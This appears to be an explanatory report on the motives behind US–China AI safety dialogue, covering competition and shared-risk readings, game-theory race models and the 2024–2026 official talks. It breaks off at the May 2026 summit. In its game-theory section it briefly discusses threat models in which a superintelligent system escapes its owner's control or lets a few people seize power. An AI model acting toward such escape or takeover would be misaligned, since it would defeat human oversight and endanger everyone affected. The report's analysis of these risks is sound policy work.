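# Why states engage in AI safety dialogue: security competition versus shared risk reduction

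## The rival explanations and what each predicts

AI safety dialogue means official or unofficial talks between states about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, whether or not they produce any commitment. The United States and China are the main case because their companies build the most capable systems and both governments treat leadership in AI as a source of national power.

The United States and China compete over AI but also discuss its dangers. In September 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two months later, after another meeting with Xi, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military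 operation and that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Observers disagree about whether governments in this position join such talks to gain an advantage, out of fear, to learn, or to be seen taking part.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models with compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools through export controls, legal limits on selling technology abroad. A developer can also gain ground by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one to acquire some of its abilities. A trailing state might ask for chips or access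 to models at a meeting about safety, which is why both come up so often in arguments about motive.

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I includes only officials, Track II only outside experts, and Track 1.5 both. One Track II example is the series of meetings on AI in national security between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the two teams had by then met regularly in neutral countries for five years, under two US administrations. Track II experts can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot commit a government.

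The outcomes of talks also vary. A dialogue is an exchange of views and obliges nobody. A confidence-building measure, such as the AI incident channel, is a practical step that makes accidents and misreadings less likely without limiting each side's capabilities. A binding limit obliges a state to refrain from something it could otherwise do, which raises the problem of verification, or how each party checks that the others comply. In 1963 Washington and Moscow signed both a confidence-building measure, the Hotline Agreement, and a binding limit, the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

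The United States and China have no binding limit on AI. They have made two declarations, one in 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons and one in November 2026 on military AI generally. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the later one does not appear in any written statement from the talks. (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Almost any government could make a declaration without giving up much, whatever its motives.

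### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* records the start of the official channel. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* covers the two official steps of 2024, and Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* covers the freeze that followed.

- **November 2023:** President Joe Biden and Xi met in California, and their governments announced a channel for consultation on AI.
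- **May 2024:** Officials held the first intergovernmental AI dialogue, in Geneva.
- **Later in 2024:** Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Also in 2024, after Geneva:** The United States gathered a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco without inviting China.
- **2025 to early 2026:** Official dialogue largely stalled while experts and companies kept meeting.
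- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new intergovernmental dialogue.
- **20 September 2026:** Trade negotiators discussed AI in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
- **25 September 2026:** The White House announced the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the incident channel.
- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.
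- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, reached the understanding on military AI.

### Competition

Chris McGuire led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing sees safety dialogues as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. In his view, the Chinese government worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists with dangerous models. He expects China, held back by a shortage of computing power, to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as US firms in 2026, and says that Chinese companies and leaders call US export controls their biggest constraint. When Americans want a meeting, Beijing can therefore use it to ask for relief from those controls. He writes that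 the US sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. China-US Focus gives a similar account of China's requests and adds that the Chinese representatives proposed joint research and development projects.

McGuire argues that China puts catching up ahead of safety, so it will refuse whatever would slow it down. His argument allows for Chinese concern about AI's dangers, and he grants that both countries would suffer if a non-state group built a biological weapon with an AI model. Chinese statements of concern therefore do little to refute him. Only an act that put safety ahead of catching up would count against his argument.

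A leading state can also use safety talks to compete, by proposing limits that preserve its lead or by writing the tests that everyone else must pass. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a 2024 Project Syndicate essay, reports second-hand that many Chinese experts suspect Washington of trying to lock China into second place, but it names none of them. One named example is Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept passive inclusion in risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defines alone, according to a summary of the article in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

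American advocates of pressure have given grounds for this suspicion. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports McGuire's view that a wider American lead would let Washington develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them. He means this as a route to safety, but to Beijing it would look much the same as a leading state setting the rules.

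Under the competition explanation, a third state attends the talks to obtain chips, models or testing know-how. If it has its own AI companies, it may also hope that the talks slow the two leading states.

### Shared risk

Xiao Qian is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, the university partner in the Brookings talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that neither power can keep an AI-enabled cyberattack or an engineered pathogen on the other side of a border. She also argues that accidents could cause a conflict. If an AI system sent a false warning or took an unintended action inside a rival's networks, the rival, with little time and little trust, could read the malfunction as an attack and retaliate. Careful testing at home would make such malfunctions rarer, but when one occurred,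 the government responsible would still need to contact the other directly to explain what had happened.

*AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) offers limited evidence about why Beijing actually attends. It mostly argues that the two governments *should* fear the same things. Xiao reports firsthand that Chinese and American experts in Track II meetings share similar concerns, but experts do not set policy. She also concedes that Beijing has published no clear agenda for the renewed dialogue. Most of what she proposes, such as emergency contact points and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, would require little sacrifice from either state, whereas the full shared-risk explanation requires a state that would accept some constraint to reduce the danger.

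The American record is no clearer. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, also says that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Bessent had earlier described the aim of the talks as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. That danger is clearly shared, but a rule against releasing such models would most restrict companies that publish their models for anyone to download, and Chinese firms are prominent among them.

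A state other than the two AI leaders has the strongest reason to fear a disaster it did not cause and the least power to prevent one. The shared-risk explanation therefore predicts that such a state would join the dialogue to urge restraint on both leaders, and would accept limits on itself to help secure that restraint.

### Parallel interest

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each government to reduce AI risk because its own security requires it, whether or not the other reciprocates (*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, 2026). For example, if a Chinese model helps a criminal design a pathogen, the Chinese police have to deal with it before diplomats do.

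Sheehan gives two reasons for dialogue. Each side can learn testing methods from the other, and each can find out what safeguards the other has. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it takes none and will be tempted to drop their own. Officials who have really worked on a risk can usually show it in conversation, even to people who do not trust them. Sheehan would judge each exchange by weighing its safety gains against its capability gains. He would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable.

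A state acting on shared risk may hold back some precautions until its rival agrees to match them, while a state acting on parallel interests takes them even if its rival does nothing. The parallel-interests explanation is therefore easy to apply to both powers. It also implies that the talks are less important than they appear, since the decisions that matter most are made at home. Under this explanation, a smaller country that uses foreign models would attend to learn how to test them.

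### Influence

*Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate essay, argues that both governments are also seeking influence, since each wants the rest of the world to see it talking. Washington led the drafting of one United Nations resolution on AI, and Beijing co-sponsored another, on helping developing countries build AI capacity. The Chinese leadership saw the Geneva talks as mainly about relations with the United States and only secondarily about AI, which would explain why the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation.

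CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House claim that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". But the Chinese government's text of the same agreement says "AI" throughout.

A state can also use AI safety dialogue to steady a wider relationship. After the Shenzhen summit, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop a spiral of new export controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* presents Xi's unusually warm welcome as a way to do that. Influence overlaps with competition here, because calmer relations might also bring China more chips.

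On this reading, third states have much to gain from safety dialogue, because a country with no frontier developer can still host a summit, chair a working group or speak for countries that are left out. Cai's demand that AI governance include the Global South appeals to those countries and wins China their support, whether or not it makes any model safer.

### What each reading predicts

The predictions below follow from each motive. Competition has two rows because trailing and leading states want different things from the same meeting.

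| Reading | Who goes to the talks | What they ask for | What the state does at home | Would it accept inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, from behind | Diplomats and trade officials with instructions on chips | Looser export controls, joint research, access to models | Drops safety rules that slow its developers | No, at least until it has caught up |
| Competition, from ahead | Security and trade officials | Limits that weigh more on the follower; its own tests as the standard | Tightens export controls and spares its own developers | Of the rival, yes; of itself, hardly |
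| Shared risk | People who can test models, with officials who can commit | Incident warnings and reciprocal limits | Takes costly precautions and offers more if the rival matches them | Yes, if it is mutual and protects secrets |
| Parallel interest | Regulators and technical staff | Testing methods; knowledge of the rival's safeguards | Takes precautions without waiting for the rival | Sees little need, but may show some of its work |
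| Influence | Senior diplomats and leaders' envoys | Joint statements, favoured wording, a leading role | Changes little beyond what foreigners will notice | Prefers promises that nobody checks |

Delegation lists are weaker evidence of motive than McGuire's use of Geneva suggests. He says that the Americans sent leading technical experts, but an Asia Society analysis says that generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran the channel and that technical expertise was sorely lacking. It adds that in both capitals, the people who know how to test frontier models are not the people with authority. A government may therefore send diplomats because no one else has a mandate to go, whatever its motive for the talks.

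A state's requests are also ambiguous evidence of its motives. A country under export controls will probably complain about them at any meeting with the country that imposed them, even if it also fears AI. It is more telling if the country makes its own safety work conditional on relief from the controls, and Sheehan would have Washington walk away from talks on those terms.

A state's refusal to allow inspections is weak evidence of its motives, because governments guard military and commercial secrets for many reasons. Acceptance by the United States or China would be strong evidence, since a state trying to overtake its rival in secret would hardly agree to inspections. Acceptance by a country with no frontier models is weak evidence because that country gives up almost nothing.

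A government can have more than one motive. Bessent described the military understanding and the need to stay ahead in one interview, and may well have meant both. Ministries also differ. The US Treasury has a central role in the AI dialogue because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent leads. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, tightened chip access three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions and then, as The Straits Times reports, played them down. In China, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the foreign ministry and the military all have a stake, and they probably want different things.

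Motives also change. The Trump administration showed little enthusiasm for official AI talks for most of its first year, as Geopolitechs describes, but by May 2026 Bessent was listing them among the main achievements of a summit. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders might change too, and bargain seriously if they came to fear American models or after a scare on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis. He notes that US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance before that crisis, and that the two governments signed the hotline and test-ban agreements nine months after it.

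## Game theory and simulation games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers have used it to work out when a state would gain by holding back on AI, and how sure it would need to be that its rival would hold back too.

### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" how states that only want to be safe can end up in an arms race. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot tell whether it means to defend or to attack, and so arms as well. This leaves the first state no safer, and perhaps less safe. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) explain in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, that the problem is worst when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike.

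Offensive and defensive AI capabilities often look alike. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way governments count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can therefore easily disagree about who is ahead.

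Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. But they think China may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted. Their evidence is mostly China's public statements and behaviour, which might look much the same if it had a secret programme.

The later international relations theorists Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd paid more attention to what a state wants beyond security. A state that wants only security would stop arming if it trusted its rival to do the same, whereas a gain-seeking state would use its rival's restraint to get ahead.

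The competition reading includes governments on both sides of this distinction. One government may try to catch up in AI because it fears what a dominant rival would do to it, and might well accept a limit that bound both sides. Another may want to dominate, and would cheat on such a limit. Both will buy the same chips as long as they don't trust their rivals.

### A worked game

Suppose two states each choose whether to limit AI development or to race. The payoffs in this table are invented, and higher numbers are better.

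| Payoff to one state | Rival limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It limits | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 (stag hunt) or 5 (prisoner's dilemma) | 2 |

The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, although any one of them could leave and catch a hare. In this game, each side prefers to limit AI development if the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither races than if both do. Security-seeking states tend to have the payoffs of a stag hunt, while gain-seeking states tend to have those of a prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't always hold, because a frightened state may feel safe only with a clear lead.

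Let p be the probability that the rival limits. A state that limits has an expected payoff of 4p. In the stag hunt, a state that races has an expected payoff of 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Limiting is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which simplifies to p ≥ 2/3.

A state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or limit will race, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and limiting only 2. If its rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 without either being greedy, although both wanted the outcome worth 4.

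In the prisoner's dilemma, if the rival limits with probability p, racing has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from limiting for every possible p. Even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by limiting, so only enforcement can make limiting worthwhile. A penalty of 2 points for racing while the rival limits would reduce the 5 to 3, and a state that trusted its rival enough would then do better by limiting.

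The two states may also have different payoffs. If one has stag hunt payoffs and its rival has prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the rival will race whatever the first state does, and the first state will get 0 if it limits. A state that is willing to limit therefore has to consider what its rival wants as well as what its rival expects.

### What talks and inspections reveal

Talk at a meeting, like a declaration, costs a government almost nothing whatever its motives, so a listener learns little from it.

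A costly signal is more informative because a state with other intentions would find it too burdensome to send. The burden has to fall mainly on the insincere state. Inspections meet this condition because they are hardest on a state with something to hide, whereas any large government can pay for a lavish summit.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the difference. Of 200 possible rivals, 100 would accept constraints on AI and 100 would not, so the starting probability that a rival is willing is 50 percent.

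- **Attending talks:** 95 of the willing rivals attend, and so do 90 of the unwilling ones. Of the 185 that attend, 95 are willing, or about 51 percent.
- **Admitting inspectors:** 50 of the willing rivals admit them, and so do 5 of the unwilling ones. Of the 55 that admit inspectors, 50 are willing, or about 91 percent.

An observer would learn more from a rival's absence from the talks than from its attendance. Only 5 willing rivals and 10 unwilling ones would stay away, so absence would lower the probability that the rival is willing to about 33 percent. This may be one reason governments keep attending. Refusing inspectors would lower the probability only to about 34 percent, because half of the willing states would refuse too.

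Repeated attendance does not help much either. Ten meetings would raise the probability to about 63 percent if each were independent evidence, but they are not, because a state usually attends the next meeting for the same reasons it attended the last.

The result for inspections depends heavily on how often an unwilling state would admit inspectors. If such a state thought it could hide a data centre, it might let them in 25 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and admission would then raise the probability only to about 67 percent.

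Even a willing rival might not hold back, because it has its own doubts. In the stag hunt, it will race if it thinks the other side probably will. So if there is a 91 percent chance that the rival is willing, the chance that it will hold back is lower than 91 percent. Both governments have to show that they are willing, and each has to know that the other has noticed.

A public promise is slightly stronger evidence than a private remark, because a government that breaks it loses credibility. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such promises are still relatively weak, because no realistic commitment could outweigh the stakes for a state that believes its survival is in question. They put more hope in checking whether the other side complies.

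### Models of an AI race

The published models resemble the worked game, but they must also include an account of where the payoffs come from. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how much winning is worth, how dangerous racing is and who bears the danger.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models several teams racing to build the first AI. The AI is assumed to be very powerful, which gives each team a reason to finish first, and teams can speed up by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them makes a disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. If the teams are countries, diplomacy might reduce that enmity. Abraham and her co-authors object that the model does not explain why the players invest in the race at all.

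Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled a similar trade-off for states adopting a dangerous military technology. A disaster would affect all of them, but a state that takes more care performs worse in the race. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, that is, when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

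Both models give reason to doubt that openness will calm a race. In *Racing to the precipice*, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn about each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart and harder if they find they are close. This matters for what states choose to discuss. Sheehan's argument for dialogue, for example, is about learning what safeguards a rival has, and a government could describe its safeguards without revealing how good its best models are.

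#### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries compete to be first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

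A country that accelerates against a cautious rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. If A is the value of coming first and B the value of coming second, its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also reduces its payoff by c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game is what the RAND team calls a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt.

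For example, suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. The gain from accelerating is then 0.25 × (10 − 2), or 2 points, so accelerating is worthwhile only if the harm from the danger is less than 2 points.

| Payoff to one country | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 3 | 1 |

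When the loss from the danger is 1, a country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. When the loss is 3, it does best by copying its rival. Under these payoffs, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival will do so is at least the gain divided by the loss. That threshold is two-thirds for a loss of 3 but only a fifth for a loss of 10, so a government that is frightened enough of AI should hold back even if it has little trust in its rival.

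But both governments have to be frightened. If one puts the harm at 1 and the other puts it at 3, the first will accelerate and the second will have to follow. Talks could help even if neither government learns the other's motives, because evidence from a dangerous model might persuade a government that the harm is greater than it had thought, even if that government came to ask for chips. Abraham's team assumes that both countries already see the risks and rewards the same way, and says that future models should include differing perceptions.

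The result also depends on assuming that the whole cost applies as soon as one country accelerates. A second racer then adds no danger, so the best reply to a racing rival is always to race. The RAND team acknowledges that a second racer might make a catastrophe more likely. If it added more than 2 points to the cost in the example above, a country would do better to stay cautious even if its rival raced, which is how a state behaves under the parallel-interest reading.

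AGI may take years, so the RAND team also modelled a race with many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with some probability, call it r, and the countries collect interim returns from their existing AI. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when

(1 − r)/r × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

where C is the interim return to a country when both are cautious and F is the return from accelerating alone. When the danger costs 1, the term in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.11. If it has a 50 percent chance, C has to exceed F by 1.

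Cooperation becomes easier if each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. Cooperation can then hold if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both countries gain more in the meantime from mutual caution than from mutual racing. The threat works only if each country can detect what the other is doing. With or without this threat, cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer, so governments that wait until the danger is obvious would find it harder to cooperate.

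#### When the race is a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises used to support a US race to superintelligence lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and want above all to survive. A rival might then attack data centres before the project was finished. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could take over their own country.

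On these assumptions, both states would much rather that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. For their argument to hold, a state that races alone must get 2 and its restrained rival 0, but their printed table, read by the usual convention, swaps these two values. They call the game a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

With those payoffs, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), where p is the probability that the rival holds back. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks that probability is above about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

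An example in the same paper suggests a much higher threshold. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, and that abstaining leaves a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would be as bad as losing control. The United States therefore goes ahead. To abstain, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China would not build superintelligence. The example leaves out the risks of war and of a takeover at home, and the case for restraint depends on adding them.

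Katzke and Futerman disagree with people who see a prisoner's dilemma mainly about whether the danger of racing grows with the reward for winning. In the RAND model, a bigger first-mover advantage makes racing more attractive but leaves the danger unchanged. Katzke and Futerman argue that a technology powerful enough to be worth racing for is therefore powerful enough to provoke a war or destroy its owner. The RAND team lists a link between danger and reward as a possible extension of its model. If the link is as strong as Katzke and Futerman claim, their conclusion seems right, but only for governments that accept their premises.

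Rendall and his co-authors expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, in which case its military advantage might not be decisive. A state that doubts the danger but still wants the economic and military benefits of better AI is closer to being in a prisoner's dilemma.

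#### Newer models

Several papers from 2026 also find that enough shared danger can make restraint rational. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

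*Racing to Ruin* (2026) is about companies, but its logic also applies to states. Each company profits from being ahead, while all of them face the same risk of disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If they cannot observe one another well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the others will stop first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds paid monitoring and secret advances to a game between two countries. In that game, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when cooperation is possible.

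Most of these results assume equal players, but the United States and China are not equals in AI. *Safety Not Guaranteed* examines a leader and a laggard deciding whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safer. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. This does not hold when they are highly hostile. On this model, a wide capability gap could make a trailing state more careful, and closing the gap would not necessarily make the world safer, even if it made that state's government less anxious.

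### Games with human players

Real people may not behave like the players in a model, so researchers have tested this by having people play. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its main result in its title, and that result is some evidence against the idea that a trailing state will be careful. An idealised experiment cannot settle the question, however, because participants who cut corners in a game do not face a real accident.

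Simulation games are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that Ross Gruetzemacher and co-authors have written about, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions as the technology advances. They can bargain, make agreements and break them. Such games can expose unforeseen problems, like an agreement that fails because a company will not cooperate with its government.

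*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI series of exercises. Participants face a scenario that is both an acute crisis for the United States and a step towards a world transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the group in working out what the crisis means. The exercises are meant to help the United States prepare, so they are better evidence of how participants think through an American crisis than of what Beijing would do.

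Role-play has another weakness as evidence of states' motives. The designers decide what the players know, how fast AI advances and how likely a disaster is, and the players bring their own ideas about how a Chinese or American leader would behave. If a player representing China refuses inspections, that may show only that the player expects China to refuse them.

### Where the payoffs come from

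In all of these models and games, someone has to decide how much each government values each outcome. An analyst who thinks Beijing or Washington would value racing alone at 5 will conclude that only enforcement can work, while one who puts it at 3 will recommend reassurance. Both can do the arithmetic correctly. People who disagree about why states attend AI safety talks largely disagree about that one number.

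A state's behaviour during a race does not show how much it values racing alone. In the worked game, a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back will race whether racing alone is worth 3 to it or 5. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see what the state did when it had good reason to expect its rival to hold back, and neither the United States nor China has yet been in that position over AI.

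## The official US–China talks, 2023 to 2026

The two governments have held one known official meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in 2024. They have also discussed AI at presidential summits and during trade talks. The public record consists mostly of readouts (each government's own short summaries) and interviews officials gave afterwards.

### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and affirmed that government experts from both countries should meet about the risks of advanced AI, according to the American account in *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). That meeting took place on 14 May 2024. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the participants as mid-level officials and says that neither government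 expected tangible results.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security on the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department also took part. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team, which included people from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Both governments listed the same Chinese bodies.

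Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on social media, and Geopolitechs published it with an English translation. The table compares the readout with Watson's statement.

| | Washington's readout | Beijing's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side |
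| Principles | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, so that rich and poor countries can benefit | People-centred AI, used for good, that is beneficial, safe and fair |
| Global rules | A global consensus based on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | US restrictions and pressure on China over AI |
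| Common ground | None stated | Both see opportunities and risks, and both will carry out what the presidents agreed |
| Further contact | Open lines of communication, as part of managing competition | Willing to communicate more with other countries, including the United States |

Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) notes that Watson did not say what misuse she meant, and that a leading role for the UN could sideline the United States. Even the statements about global rules were therefore partly about who would write those rules.

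Only Beijing claimed any common ground. It may have wanted to look like Washington's equal partner, or it may have been really worried about AI. The Biden administration faced an election that year and may have had its own reasons for not advertising agreement with China.

The English translation of the Chinese readout lists "other issues of mutual concern" among the topics, but the Chinese words mean issues that concern each side separately. The agenda therefore probably had room for grievances, and Beijing may not have been diverting a technical meeting when it complained about chips.

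#### McGuire's account

According to McGuire, the American experts outlined the greatest shared risks while the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. As a former official responsible for the policy, he knows things that outsiders do not. But he also has a stake in how people judge the meeting, and his case for pressure on China relies on this account.

The list of Chinese ministries shows that his description is incomplete. The internet regulator oversees AI services in China, and the science and industry ministries also have responsibilities for technology. But the readouts name no Chinese participant except Yang, and a ministry could have sent either an engineer or someone from its international office.

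The readouts are no more informative about the Americans, naming only Chhabra and Center, who both held policy posts. The Commerce Department housed both the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models, and the bureau that enforces export controls, and neither readout specifies which of them sent people. The published record therefore can't confirm McGuire's "leading technical experts", and the Asia Society analysis suggests otherwise, since it found technical expertise sorely lacking in the channel.

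McGuire is right that Beijing complained about the controls, since the Chinese foreign ministry said so itself. He does not mention that the Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, which is not really a risk the two countries share.

Geopolitechs partly supports McGuire. According to people familiar with the talks, many on the American side were dissatisfied, and some complained privately that the Chinese delegation was made up largely of diplomats and general policy officials and did not seriously engage with the risks of frontier models. These complaints come from the same American circle as McGuire's, so they add little independent evidence.

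The two sides may also have understood the subject differently. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* draws on its writer's participation in Track II meetings and reports that Chinese policymakers and industry people talk about chip restrictions, model registration and content rules when the topic is AI safety. Americans talk about catastrophes and loss of control. A Chinese official who raised chips in Geneva may have been seeking an advantage, or may have thought chips were part of the topic. The meeting shows that Beijing would not discuss AI without discussing the chip controls, but it does not show that Beijing came because of them.

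### The nuclear pledge and the missing second round

In 2022 the United States committed to keeping humans in control of its nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official urged China to do the same, according to RSIS. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together that November.

The pledge therefore required nothing new of Washington, while Beijing changed its position. It is hard to say how much Beijing gave up. An estimate from January 2024 put China's arsenal at about 500 warheads and the American one at 3,708. The country with the smaller force has more reason to fear that a first strike would leave nobody alive to order a reply, so it might have some use for an automatic system. But no government can see inside another's nuclear command, and neither country agreed to inspections.

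The pledge fits the shared-risk reading better than anything agreed in Geneva, because it concerns a disaster both countries would suffer. But it is a declaration, and a state with any of the other motives could have made it. McGuire calls it sensible and important. He also thinks nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability where the two governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

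The Geneva talks had no second round. RSIS had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend them, and Geopolitechs reports that the administration concentrated on chips and computing power instead. The change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, because Biden's officials did not hold another round in the eight months they had left after Geneva. American disappointment with the first meeting probably contributed.

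Chinese analysts also doubted American commitments. Some feared that Congress or a later president could undo a deal, and that China's concessions under it would then serve as evidence that China was not complying. Even so, McGuire writes that the Chinese government had long sought a safety dialogue. If he is right, the two-year gap mainly reflects Washington's belief that it was losing little by staying away.

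### Beijing, May 2026

On 24 April 2026 a US Treasury official told the media that Trump and Xi would discuss AI at their coming summit, including ways to coordinate on safety and on threats from non-state actors. On 7 May a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about possible talks, but its spokesperson had no information to give, according to Geopolitechs.

On 14 May, during the summit, David Lawder of Reuters reported that the delegations were discussing guardrails that would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. As he describes it, the protocol would not limit what either government could build.

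The Treasury had an urgent reason to care about misuse. Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their systems. Bessent said the Treasury was working with the 11 largest US banks on this.

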